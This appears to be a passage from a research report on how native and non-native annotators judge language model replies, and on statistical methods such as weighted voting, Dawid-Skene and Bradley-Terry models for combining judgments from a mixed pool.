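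Earlier research had similar results. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) re-examined a claim that machine translation from Chinese had matched human translation, using professional translators and bilingual people without translation qualifications. It also cites a project covering eleven languages in which crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professionals did and made very few corrections. Freitag and colleagues describe this line of research as showing that professionals could distinguish human from machine translations where crowd workers could not.

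However, the professional translators may have known the source language better, taken more care or understood the instructions better, and the comparison cannot show which mattered most. WMT's ratings also differ in method, not only in who gave them, because its crowd workers judged the English translations against a human reference translation instead of the Chinese original.

Even trained native speakers disagreed about fluency. Six professionals marked errors in the translations from Chinese, and their penalties for fluency ranged from 0.33 to 1.13 points per sentence. Freitag and colleagues gave them similar amounts of work from every system, so the range probably reflects different standards for fluency more than differences in the material.

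These disagreements had little effect on the overall ranking because the professionals rated most fluency errors as minor. In the German translations, they rated 24% of accuracy errors as major, but only about 2% of fluency errors. A ranking based on accuracy errors alone would have been almost the same. Annotators who give only an overall preference don't apply fixed weights to errors, so awkward wording can count for more than a mistranslation.

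Training can also outweigh a native speaker's advantage. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked people to classify uses of "they" in Reddit comments as referring to a group, an unspecified person (as in "any expert worth their salt") or a particular person. Seven students in Zurich, all second-language speakers of English who had done well in linguistics classes, classified 80.8% correctly. Native speakers from an online recruitment platform classified 68.5% correctly if they listed English language as an area of expertise and 69.0% if they did not.

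With only seven students, the difference between them and the native speakers was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Two of the students had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which probably helped. The experiment therefore does not show that second-language speakers are better at this task, but it gives recruiters no reason to prefer an untrained native speaker to a trained second-language speaker when the task has written definitions. That may not hold for idiom, where annotators have to rely on their own sense of what people say.

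### The missing comparison on model replies

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared how native and non-native annotators judge the same language model replies while also recording when they acquired the language. The closest is *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025), which reports a public contest between chatbots in Basque. Over two weeks, about 1,680 people compared pairs of replies and gave 12,890 preferences. The contest was open to Basque speakers of any level, and everyone reported their proficiency and education when they registered.

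Participants judged the content and the language of the replies separately, and gave an overall verdict if the two judgments conflicted. Sainz and colleagues asked about language separately because some models still write poor Basque. That should make differences between native speakers and learners easier to find than in English. But the main rankings combine everyone's votes, and self-reported proficiency would not show how old people were when they learned Basque.

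A different mix of participants could have put another model first if native speakers and learners disagreed even slightly about the top three. On language quality, GPT-4o scored 1093, the researchers' own largest model 1083 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1082, with margins of error of about 10 to 13 points. The weakest model scored 783, far too low for a slight disagreement to have put it first. Researchers could check whether the mix mattered by fitting separate Bradley–Terry scores for each level of proficiency, if the published votes can be matched to participants' proficiency.

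*How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using synthetic speech. Native English speakers and native Japanese speakers rated the naturalness of the same machine-generated English, which imitated Japanese speakers of varying proficiency. Under one set of instructions, the English listeners marked down speech modelled on less proficient speakers more than the Japanese listeners did. The researchers suggest that the English listeners, who were less used to the accent, mistook it for a fault in the system.

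Under another set of instructions, the two groups responded to proficiency about equally. When the researchers told listeners to judge the recordings as non-native speech, the link between accent and naturalness was generally weakest, though it never disappeared. Writing has no exact counterpart to accent, but a question's wording could affect text annotators in the same way. Asking "Which reply sounds more natural?" encourages native speakers to penalise anything foreign, while asking "Which reply would a reader understand more easily?" may not.

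*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that records when its annotators started learning English. The 21 annotators, most of them non-native speakers, judged whether a sentence followed from a text or a picture. They had started English between the ages of 3 and 14, at 7.7 on average. But the paper does not compare the labels of earlier and later starters, and the study had no group of native speakers to compare them with. The task is also closer to natural language inference than to rating a chatbot's replies. The dataset mainly shows that a project can collect annotators' starting ages with one extra question on a form.

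The missing comparison has not yet been run, and the indirect evidence supports only rough predictions. Proficient non-native annotators should mostly choose the same reply as native speakers when one is clearly more complete or easier to follow. Their choices should be less consistent when the replies differ only in idiom, and they may favour wording that resembles their first language. There is no good reason to expect either group to give lower scores overall, and individuals will probably differ more than the groups do.

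Annotators' occupations could make these predictions wrong. A Persian-speaking English teacher might notice every missing article in the ungrammatical reply about sunlight and mark it down more heavily than a native speaker who understood it at once and read on.

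## How much annotator disagreement comes from language background?

Language background accounts for only about a fifth of the disagreement between a native speaker and an advanced learner on Yoo and colleagues' sentiment task, by the earlier estimate. But choosing between two model replies leaves much more room for taste than judging whether a review is positive, which usually has a right answer.

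### Why two annotators disagree

Suppose two annotators choose different replies to the question about sunlight. There are several possible reasons:

- One of them slipped, for example by clicking on the wrong reply.
- The instructions did not say whether accuracy matters more than style, so each annotator decided alone.
- The question is ambiguous. The user may want only a figure, or an explanation as well.
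- One annotator likes a relaxed tone and the other does not.
- One knows English better and noticed that light "does its travel" is unidiomatic.

*Who and What?* (2026) describes a similar classification, which traces disagreement to errors, annotators, items, and the guidelines and setting. Language background is a characteristic of the annotator, but it affects only some items. If both replies are in idiomatic English, knowing idiom better makes no difference. The share of disagreement that comes from language background therefore depends on the replies in the dataset as well as the annotators.

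We can seldom tell from a single round of judgments why annotators disagree. Asking them again can help, because they are unlikely to repeat a slip. Riedler and colleagues had annotators judge the same statement twice, first against a short text and later against the photograph that the text described. In one item, the text described a dog playing with a football, and the statement was that the dog was happy. Two of the five annotators thought that this followed, and three thought that nobody could tell. All five gave the same answer both times, so they probably disagreed about whether playing shows that a dog is happy.

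### From noise to information

Researchers long treated disagreement mainly as error. Dawid and Skene's well-known 1979 statistical model assumes that every item has one correct label and estimates those labels together with each annotator's reliability. Aroyo and Welty challenged that assumption in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), arguing that a crowd's range of answers can show the range of reasonable interpretations. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that disagreements about whether one sentence follows from another often persisted when they collected more ratings or varied the context.

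In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) brought this work together and argued that label variation affects how researchers collect data, train models and evaluate them. She also listed public datasets that keep every annotator's label. By 2026, researchers were trying to measure how much of the disagreement in a dataset is error and how much reflects stable differences between people.

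Language background complicates this debate because consistent disagreement is not always a difference of taste. An annotator may reasonably prefer the stiff reply about sunlight because it has the right figure. But an annotator who prefers it because they didn't notice the missing articles has misjudged its grammar, even if they would make the same choice every time.

### Why people split over model replies

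Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two English preference datasets. In MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies. In HelpSteer2, from NVIDIA, three to five annotators scored each reply from 1 to 5. The researchers worked out preferences from these scores and restored the high-disagreement pairs that the published version had left out.

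Annotators diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, meaning that they preferred different replies and at least one preference was more than slight. Agreement was low in both datasets. Kappa, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

To find out why people disagreed, the researchers developed a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them then classified 50 new pairs from each, with moderate agreement (kappa just under 0.6). A pair could have several causes, and these were the most common:

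| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, often in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not mistakes. However, they inferred the causes of disagreement from the prompts and replies, and their categories don't include grammar or idiom. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and got answers of 356 and 53 words. An annotator who reads English slowly might prefer the shorter answer for that reason, and the researchers would still have attributed the disagreement to length. Both projects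 required annotators to be fluent in English, a requirement that native speakers and proficient learners both meet.

MultiPref had experts and ordinary crowd workers judge the same pairs, and it defined experts by their education. Comparing the two groups would therefore test the effect of education, not language background. The kappa of 0.27 covers all annotators together, so it does not show whether experts agreed more with one another than with the crowd workers.

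These disagreements can disappear when a model judges the responses. In MultiPref, an LLM judge chose a winner in 74% of pairs where annotators' preferences diverged, almost the same share as in pairs where they agreed (73%).

### Dividing up the variance

Researchers measure how much each source contributes by dividing up the variance, which is the average squared distance of the ratings from their overall mean. In this invented example, two native speakers and two later learners rate two replies from 0 to 10 for how natural they sound.

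| Annotator | Reply A | Reply B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speaker 1 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Native speaker 2 | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Later learner 1 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Later learner 2 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Average | 7 | 3 | 5 |

The variance of the eight ratings is 8.5, and it has four parts:

- Items: the two replies average 7 and 3, each 2 points from the overall mean of 5. This contributes 2² = 4.
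- Groups: the native speakers average 4.5 and the learners 5.5, each half a point from the mean. This contributes 0.5² = 0.25.
- Individuals within groups: each annotator's average is 2 points from their group's average, which contributes another 4.
- Leftover noise: native speaker 1 averages 2.5, and reply A scores 2 points above the mean, so we would expect this person to give it 4.5. The actual rating was 5. All eight ratings miss by half a point, which contributes 0.25.

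When annotators rate the same reply, the variance between them is 4.5, and the difference between the groups accounts for about 6% of it. Individuals' overall strictness or leniency accounts for sixteen times as much. With only four people, the small group difference could be chance. Real analyses use many more annotators and a regression model that allows for this. Variance that neither factor explains can include both noise and a person's liking for a particular reply, which researchers can separate only if people rate the same reply more than once.

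The example assumes that being a later learner raises the ratings of both replies equally, which would not affect a choice between them. Choices change when the gap between learners' and native speakers' ratings differs from one reply to the other. Suppose learners rate reply A one point lower than native speakers do, and reply B one point higher. The two groups then have the same overall average, but the learners' preference for A is two points weaker. An analysis that compared only overall averages would find no effect of language background.

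In the avatar survey, later learners similarly rated the human signer slightly lower than early signers did and the synthesized avatar higher. *Who and What?* describes the same kind of pattern in toxicity judgments, where more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other annotators did, but texts in African American English as more toxic. A study of language background therefore needs a separate term for how each group reacts to each kind of item.

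The result also depends on what counts as an error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analysed a dataset in which four annotators judged, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence followed from the other. The annotators explained their answers and, two months later, reviewed everyone's answers and explanations without knowing whose they were. When any departure from the consensus counted as an error, the variance between items was 0.55 and the variance between annotators was only 0.09. When an answer counted as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, the variance between items was close to zero and the variance between annotators was 1.41.

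Chew and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people. But with only four annotators, one unusually self-critical person could account for much of their second result. Some pairs of annotators also consistently accepted each other's reasoning, which could mean they shared an interpretation or just a shortcut.

### A significant difference can predict little

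Even when two groups differ reliably on average, a person's group may be a poor predictor of their answer. *Using Sentiment Analysis to Investigate Peer Feedback* (Exline, Duffin and colleagues, 2025) compared native and non-native English speakers on an online computer science degree in the United States. Students rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the peer-feedback system had improved their course experience. The 187 non-native speakers averaged 4.91 and the 287 native speakers 4.46, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.004).

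But ratings within each group had a standard deviation of 1.41, about three times the gap between the averages. If the ratings follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen non-native speaker would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen native speaker only about 59% of the time. Native-speaker status explains about 2% of the variance in ratings. The students were rating part of a course, not the quality of a text, so their ratings do not show which group would be more lenient towards model replies. The results also illustrate why a low p-value is a poor guide to individuals, since even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant with enough participants.

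Other characteristics of annotators usually explain little too. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) analysed ten sets of subjective judgments of qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. The annotators' recorded traits, mostly demographics and sometimes attitudes, explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. Differences between the texts explained between 20% and 73%, and much of the rest remained unexplained. By comparison, similar traits explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

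In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked only at disagreements about the same text in three datasets on offensive or unsafe language. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of that variation. Overall, pairs of annotators agreed 63–71% of the time, and belonging to the same demographic group changed this by at most 3.1 percentage points.

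### Predicting labels from demographics

If demographics strongly shaped individual judgments, a model given an annotator's characteristics should predict their labels better. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this with 5,002 people's judgments of whether online comments were toxic. Their basic model learned each person's labelling habits separately. A second version added a shared component for each group, defined by age, gender, education or sexual orientation. A third used the same design but assigned people to groups at random.

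Using the real groups did not significantly improve on the basic model or the random groups. For women, for example, the three versions scored 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 out of 100. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. But the basic model already had each annotator's labels for other comments, so their demographics could add little.

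Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model on 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment from 2,614 people. For annotators in the training data, adding age, gender, race and education improved predictions a little, and adding a unique ID for each annotator improved them much more. For annotators the model had never seen, demographics hardly helped.

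The researchers then found that the earlier improvement came mainly from annotators whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, for example, that description identifies her. The model had learned the habits of these individuals rather than how people with their characteristics tend to judge. A project that recorded age of acquisition and first language could run into the same problem, especially with few annotators, because a detailed profile might fit only one person.

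*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) also found that past behaviour was more informative than self-description for predicting Reddit users' verdicts on other people's conduct. Demographic statements were the most useful self-disclosures, but five of a user's comments on similar matters predicted their verdicts better. This suggests that a preference project may learn more about an annotator from a few trial comparisons than from a form.

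Demographics are more useful for predicting average judgments than individual ones. Independent individual differences with variance σ² contribute only σ²/n to the variance of an average over n people, whereas averaging does not shrink a difference shared by a whole group. When Wang and colleagues gave language models the annotators' demographics, accuracy on individual judgments of offensiveness barely changed, from 58.7% to 58.9% at best. But the mean squared error in predicting the average judgment of all the annotators fell from 0.191 to 0.128. Part of this improvement came from better estimates of how people in general would judge a text, not from knowledge of group differences.

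A small effect of language background can decide a close ranking of models because a difference between native speakers and learners remains in a large pool of annotators, while individual quirks largely cancel out.

Recruiting more people from the same background does not solve this. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) models people who try to predict how a group would judge a text. If their errors have variance V and an average correlation γ, the variance of their combined error is

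V × (γ + (1 − γ)/n).

With V = 4 and γ = 0.1, the average of ten people's judgments has a variance of 0.76, and adding more people cannot bring it below 0.4. The same arithmetic applies when learners all misread a phrase, as happened with the Indonesian phrase for "religion", and when native speakers share a dislike of foreign-sounding English.

None of these prediction studies tested age of acquisition, and the 2025 study used only annotators in the United States. Language background may matter more than age or gender for judgments of idiom, because it affects what people can notice. In the avatar survey, age of acquisition accounted for up to 15% of the variation in a rating, though part of that reflected differences between deaf and hearing participants.

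Some preference datasets would allow a more direct test. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) records English proficiency for its 1,500 participants, of whom 59% are native speakers. The follow-up, *PRISM-X* (2026), has 530 participants and nearly the same share of native speakers. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compares preferences for written and spoken replies, also records proficiency, but only 11 of its 94 participants are non-native speakers, too few for a useful comparison.

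### What a record of starting ages can show

Riedler and colleagues recorded when each of their 21 annotators started learning English. Five people judged each of the 225 statements, against both the text and the photograph. All five gave the same answer for 105 of the texts and 92 of the photographs. The annotators rated their confidence from 1 to 6 and averaged about 4.7 even on texts where they split three to two, so many of them disagreed without feeling unsure.

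Researchers could use these records to check whether annotators who started English later gave different labels, felt less confident or disagreed more with the others. They could also check whether annotators with the same first language agreed more often, since seven were native Italian speakers and five were native German speakers. Each annotator judged only some of the items, so a fair comparison would have to account for the difficulty of those items.

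The study is too small and its annotators too similar to reveal much about starting age. With 21 people, a correlation would have to reach about 0.43 to be statistically significant. None of the annotators had started later than 14, and Hartshorne and colleagues found little effect of starting age up to about 12, at least among people with long experience in English-speaking countries. All the annotators rated their English reading at 5 or 6 out of 6, and they could look up unfamiliar words. Finding no effect of starting age on their labels would therefore reveal little about people who began learning English at 25.

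Without native speakers for comparison, the records also cannot show how much of the disagreement came from language. Earlier annotators had labelled all 225 texts "neutral", meaning the text neither proved nor ruled out the statement. The new annotators' majority vote changed 31 of these labels to "entailment". The new annotators may have missed a nuance in the English, but the old labels may equally have been wrong, or the items may have two reasonable readings.

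If native speakers and learners with similar education labelled the same items, researchers could compare how often pairs of native speakers, pairs of learners and mixed pairs disagree. If mixed pairs disagreed most, the two groups would probably be reading some items differently. If pairs of learners disagreed most, inconsistent understanding among learners would be a likelier explanation.

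## How can judgments from a mixed pool be weighted?

If native speakers and learners read some items differently, the answer recorded in a dataset depends on how much each person's vote counts. A project can count every vote equally, or it can fit a statistical model that estimates how reliable each annotator is. Most of these methods assume that every item has a right answer, which is true of questions about a missing article but not of questions about which tone is preferable.

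### Counting every vote once

A majority vote works best when annotators are about equally good, each is right more often than wrong, and they make mistakes independently. Larger panels are more accurate under these conditions, which go back to the Marquis de Condorcet's work of 1785.

In the spoken test by Dąbrowska and colleagues, the immersion learners rejected 77% of the ungrammatical sentences. Suppose three learners with that success rate hear the same bad sentence. All three reject it with probability 0.77³, or 0.46, and exactly two reject it with probability 3 × 0.77² × 0.23, or 0.41. The majority therefore catches the error about 87% of the time. The same sums for larger panels and for good sentences give these figures:

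| Panel | Bad sentences rejected | Good sentences wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One learner | 77% | 13% |
| Majority of three learners | 87% | 5% |
| Majority of five learners | 92% | 2% |
| Majority of seven learners | 95% | 1% |
| One native speaker | 93% | 5% |

Five independent learners would catch errors about as often as one native speaker and raise fewer false alarms.

### Giving better judges more weight

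When annotators differ in ability, giving their votes equal weight wastes information. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, asked how a group should decide when its members share a goal but differ in ability, like the heads of a firm's production, marketing and personnel departments. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give a short proof of Nitzan and Paroush's answer.

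Suppose each annotator is right with some probability p, they make mistakes independently, and a sentence is equally likely to be good or bad. If the sentence is good, the probability of a particular set of votes is the product of p for everyone who said "good" and 1 − p for everyone who said "bad". If it is bad, p and 1 − p swap places. Dividing the first product by the second leaves a factor of p/(1 − p) for each "good" vote and (1 − p)/p for each "bad" one. Logarithms turn this product into a sum in which each vote has the weight

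w = ln(p/(1 − p)).

The group is most likely to be right if it chooses the answer with the larger total weight. Someone who guesses has a weight of zero. Someone who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their vote counts towards the opposite answer.

The native speakers in the spoken test were right 94% of the time and the immersion learners 82%, averaged over good and bad sentences. Their weights are 2.75 and 1.52, so one native vote counts as much as about 1.8 learner votes. In a panel of three, weighting changes the result only if one person's weight exceeds the combined weight of the other two. Two learners have a combined weight of 3.03, so they would still outvote a native speaker.

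But a single weight hides the fact that the learners were better at accepting good sentences than at rejecting bad ones. We can instead ask how much more likely each answer is if the sentence is bad than if it is good, or the other way round:

| Answer | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Native speaker says "bad" | ln(0.93/0.05) | 2.9 |
| Native speaker says "good" | ln(0.95/0.07) | 2.6 |
| Learner says "bad" | ln(0.77/0.13) | 1.8 |
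| Learner says "good" | ln(0.87/0.23) | 1.3 |

A learner's approval is now the weakest evidence, because learners also approve many bad sentences. One native objection (2.92) narrowly outweighs two learner approvals (2.66 together), so the probability that the sentence is bad is about 57%. A third approval raises the learners' total to 3.99, which makes the sentence probably good. If native speakers wrongly rejected 7% of good sentences instead of 5%, two learner approvals would be enough to outweigh the objection.

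These weights also assume that half the sentences are bad, as in the test, but errors are rarer in real model outputs. If one sentence in ten is bad, we add ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.2, to the total for "bad" before counting votes. A sentence that one native speaker rejects is then bad about 67% of the time. A sentence that one learner rejects is bad only about 40% of the time, so most of a single learner's flags would be false alarms.

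The gap between the groups is very small when they compare two written replies. By the earlier estimate, native speakers would pick the grammatical sentence from a pair about 99% of the time and immersion learners about 97%, so a native speaker's vote should carry only about a third more weight than a learner's. The factor of nine in the first weighting example would be far too large for grammar.

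Group averages are a crude basis for weighting individuals, whose scores vary a lot. A project can test each annotator instead, but a short test can mislead. Someone who gets two out of two items right has an observed accuracy of 100%, which would give them infinite weight. For an annotator who gets k of m test items right, Berend and Kontorovich derive the weight

w = ln((α + k)/(β + m − k)),

where α and β describe what the project expects before testing. Setting both to 1 treats every level of accuracy as equally likely. Two out of two then gives a weight of ln 3, or 1.1, while 18 out of 20 gives ln(19/3), or 1.8. In the researchers' simulations with panels of five, this rule beat the others they tried when the expectations were correct. Putting raw test scores into the simpler formula needed about 60 test items per person before it beat a much more cautious rule.

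### When annotators make the same mistakes

The assumption most likely to fail in a mixed pool is that raters make mistakes independently. Learners who share a first language tend to find the same things hard, so they may miss the same errors.

Suppose that five learners with the same first language each catch 77% of errors, as before, but that 15% of the errors involve a point of grammar that speakers of that language never notice. Each learner catches about 91% of the remaining errors, independently of the others. A majority of the five now catches 84% of all errors instead of 92%, and adding more learners with that first language cannot raise this above 85%. Adding people with a different first language might, since they would probably miss different errors.

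Shared mistakes also make the log-odds weights wrong. If five learners always give the same answer, their votes contain no more information than one vote. Their approval of a sentence should count for 1.3 in total, less than a native speaker's objection at 2.9. But the formula adds their weights as if they had judged independently, so the learners outvote the native speaker by 6.7 to 2.9.

Native speakers share blind spots too. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) recall a project to mark names in texts, where annotators tended to miss the same difficult names. High agreement between annotators can therefore mean that they all made the same mistakes.

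When a group does worse than chance, as the Catalan signers who chose the wrong giraffe did, adding votes makes the majority less accurate. If each member has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, a majority of five 32% and a majority of seven 29%. Negative weights would solve this only if the project team already knew which answers were wrong.

### Estimating reliability from the votes alone

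Many projects have no test items. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced this problem with patient records, where different doctors had recorded different things about the same patient and nobody knew the truth. Their method works in four steps:

1. Guess the label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each annotator answered "good" or "bad" for items with each label. Also count how common each label is.
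3. Use these rates to work out the probability of each label for every item.
4. Return to step 2, counting an item that is 80% likely to be bad as 0.8 of a bad item and 0.2 of a good one. Repeat until the numbers settle.

In step 3, the probability that an item has label t is proportional to

π(t) × C₁(t, y₁) × C₂(t, y₂) × …

Here π(t) is the share of items whose true label is t, and C₁(t, y₁) is the rate at which annotator 1 answers y₁ on those items.

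Passonneau and Carpenter work through an example with two categories, called "bad" (20% of sentences) and "good" (80%) here. Two annotators answer "bad" and a third answers "good". When a sentence is bad, the three give these answers with probabilities 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1. When it is good, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. The score for "bad" is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1, or 0.00975, and the score for "good" is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.0768. The sentence therefore has an 89% probability of being good, although the majority answered "bad". This is partly because good sentences are more common, but "good" would win even if the two categories were equally common, because the third annotator is much more reliable.

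The method handles leniency well because it treats an objection from an annotator who rarely objects as strong evidence, even though that annotator often disagrees with the others. But someone who answers "good" 90% of the time regardless of the sentence has no effect on the result.

An alternative called GLAD gives each annotator one number for ability and each item one number for difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends GLAD when some items are harder than others, and Dawid and Skene's model when annotators make some kinds of mistakes more often than others. Later learners' mistakes follow this second pattern, so Dawid and Skene's model suits them better.

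Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied this model to preference data, using the labels "A is better", "B is better" and "tie". They dropped the pairs that came out as ties and gave more weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. For a Llama model trained on MultiPref, the win rate on one automatic benchmark rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. For a Qwen model trained the same way, it fell from 78.2% to 77.1%, though most other results improved.

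The reliability scores need careful interpretation. The average in MultiPref was 0.65 out of 1, and most of the 227 annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Huang and colleagues found that the very low scores belonged mainly to people who had labelled few pairs, so a project that dismissed its lowest scorers would often dismiss newcomers. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each judgment's position in the list instead, but the same position may belong to different people on different items.

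The share of MultiPref pairs labelled as ties rose from 12% under simple averaging to 29%. Huang and colleagues see this as removing noise. But most of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined in this dataset came from things like length and format, so some of the discarded "ties" may be pairs on which people had firm, opposite preferences.

### Adding reliability to Bradley–Terry

Dawid and Skene's model treats each pair of replies separately. To rank many replies or models, researchers add a reliability term to the Bradley–Terry model. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, did this in a model they call Crowd-BT, which sets the probability that annotator k prefers reply A to reply B at

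η × σ(rA − rB) + (1 − η) × σ(rB − rA).

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and η is annotator k's reliability. With η = 1 the formula reduces to that model, with η = 0.5 the annotator is guessing, and with η = 0 they consistently report the opposite of the right answer.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use another form, in which the annotator's competence β multiplies the difference between the scores:

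σ(β × (rA − rB)).

The two forms suit different kinds of annotator. When the scores of two replies differ by 1, an annotator with η = 0.8 chooses the better reply 64% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 does so 62% of the time. When the scores differ by 4, the figures are 79% and 88%. The first annotator occasionally clicks on the wrong reply, however obvious the choice. The second has trouble only with close calls, which is closer to what the avatar ratings suggest about late signers.

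With ordinary annotators, either form helps only a little. Chen and colleagues had 624 people decide which of two passages was harder to read, and compared the resulting ranking with the passages' official reading levels. Plain Bradley–Terry put 68.2% of pairs in the right order and Crowd-BT 69.8%. Taking a majority vote on each pair first gave 66.9%, presumably because it discards the difference between a narrow result and a unanimous one. On a slightly smaller version of the same data, Shejole and colleagues' method scored 69.6%. On a set of 250,000 judgments about which of two faces was older, it scored 79.2%, against 79.0% for plain Bradley–Terry.

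The gains are much larger when many annotators answer at random. Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the face data until they made up 44% of the pool, and the ranking from plain Bradley–Terry got much worse while theirs held up. These methods therefore protect well against careless work, but this doesn't show whether they can recognise expertise.

### When the minority knows better

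Suppose four learners and one native speaker judge 100 sentences. Fifty are good, thirty have plain grammatical errors, and twenty have errors of idiom such as "does its travel". The native speaker judges every sentence correctly. The learners all accept the twenty sentences with idiom errors but judge the other eighty correctly.

Dawid and Skene's method might begin with the majority vote, which labels 70 sentences good and 30 bad. By that standard, the learners have made no mistakes, while the native speaker has wrongly rejected 20 of the 70 "good" sentences, or 29%. The next round gives the learners even more influence, so the labels never change and the native speaker, the most accurate person in the pool, ends up with the lowest reliability score.

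The independence assumption makes this worse. If the learners had each missed twenty errors independently, they would rarely have missed the same twenty, so under the model a fussy native speaker is a far more probable explanation.

The Bradley–Terry versions have the same weakness. As Xie and colleagues explain, these models give less weight to annotators whose choices look nearly random given the estimated scores, which come mostly from the majority. If reliabilities can be negative, the votes do not determine which end of the ranking is the top, because reversing the sign of every score and every annotator's reliability leaves the probability of the votes unchanged. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) traces this ambiguity to earlier work on these models.

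*Users as Annotators* (2025) relies on an outside reference instead. Its method shows people replies from a stronger and a weaker model, treats those who usually prefer the stronger one as attentive, and trains only on their votes. This is reasonable when one model is better in every way. But if the stronger model knows more and writes worse Basque, native speakers who care about the language might prefer the weaker one, and the method would discard their votes as inattentive.

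Test items with known answers can help a great deal. Chen and colleagues simulated a pool in which the average annotator agreed with the truth only a third of the time. Crowd-BT ordered 11% of pairs correctly when it started with every annotator rated as reliable, and 90% when it started with each annotator's score on five pairs with known answers. Known answers made no difference in pools with mostly good annotators.

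If no expert is available, Chen and colleagues suggest trusting a pair when more than ten people have judged it and at least 90% of them agree. That would be risky in a pool of ten native speakers and ninety later learners, because a mistake that every learner made would meet the 90% threshold even if all the native speakers disagreed.

Projects also use trusted items to set the starting values for Dawid and Skene's method. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-labelled items for this when combining the labels of two language models. A project can also keep the trusted labels fixed in all later rounds.

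The test items have to contain the kind of error that matters. If the only errors are missing articles, the four learners in the example will look perfectly reliable. A single score for all kinds of error is not enough either. Suppose that on the test each learner accepts a quarter of all bad sentences and the native speaker rejects one good sentence in a hundred. On the next unidiomatic sentence, the four learners' approvals add up to about 4 × ln(1/0.25), or 5.5. The native speaker's objection counts for about ln(1/0.01), or 4.6, so the sentence is still rated acceptable.

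Scoring idiom separately solves the problem. The learners accept every idiom error and every good sentence, so their approval on idiom has a weight of ln(1/1), which is zero. The native speaker's objection then decides the label. The learners keep their full weight on articles and verb endings.

### When there is nothing to be right about

If native speakers like a relaxed tone and learners prefer a plain one, neither group is mistaken. But a model that estimates reliability would tend to score the smaller group low for disagreeing with the larger one. Huang and colleagues assume that each pair has a "true preference", which they describe as a statistical summary of different opinions, not an objectively correct answer. The effect on training is much the same as if it were a correct answer, because each pair either ends up with one winner or is dropped.

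Other models predict each annotator's label separately. In 2022, Davani and colleagues trained networks with one shared part that processes the text and a separate output for each annotator. A project can combine the predictions by majority vote, or measure how much they differ to find items that people are likely to dispute.

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in the same year, also predicts individual annotators' answers, but it lets the project choose whose answers count. The project specifies the make-up of a jury, such as six native speakers and six later learners. The system draws annotators who fit, predicts how each would vote, and repeats this with new juries to find the typical verdict. In the earlier sunlight example, a pool of ninety later learners and ten native speakers gave reply A 44% of the votes. Juries split evenly between the groups would give it 60%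 on average, because each group's weight no longer depends on how many of its members signed up.

But a jury's verdict is only as good as the model's predictions of how its members would judge. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic information hardly improved predictions for people who weren't in the training data. A project should therefore fill its juries with annotators who have already judged many items, rather than use a model to predict the judgments of a typical native speaker.

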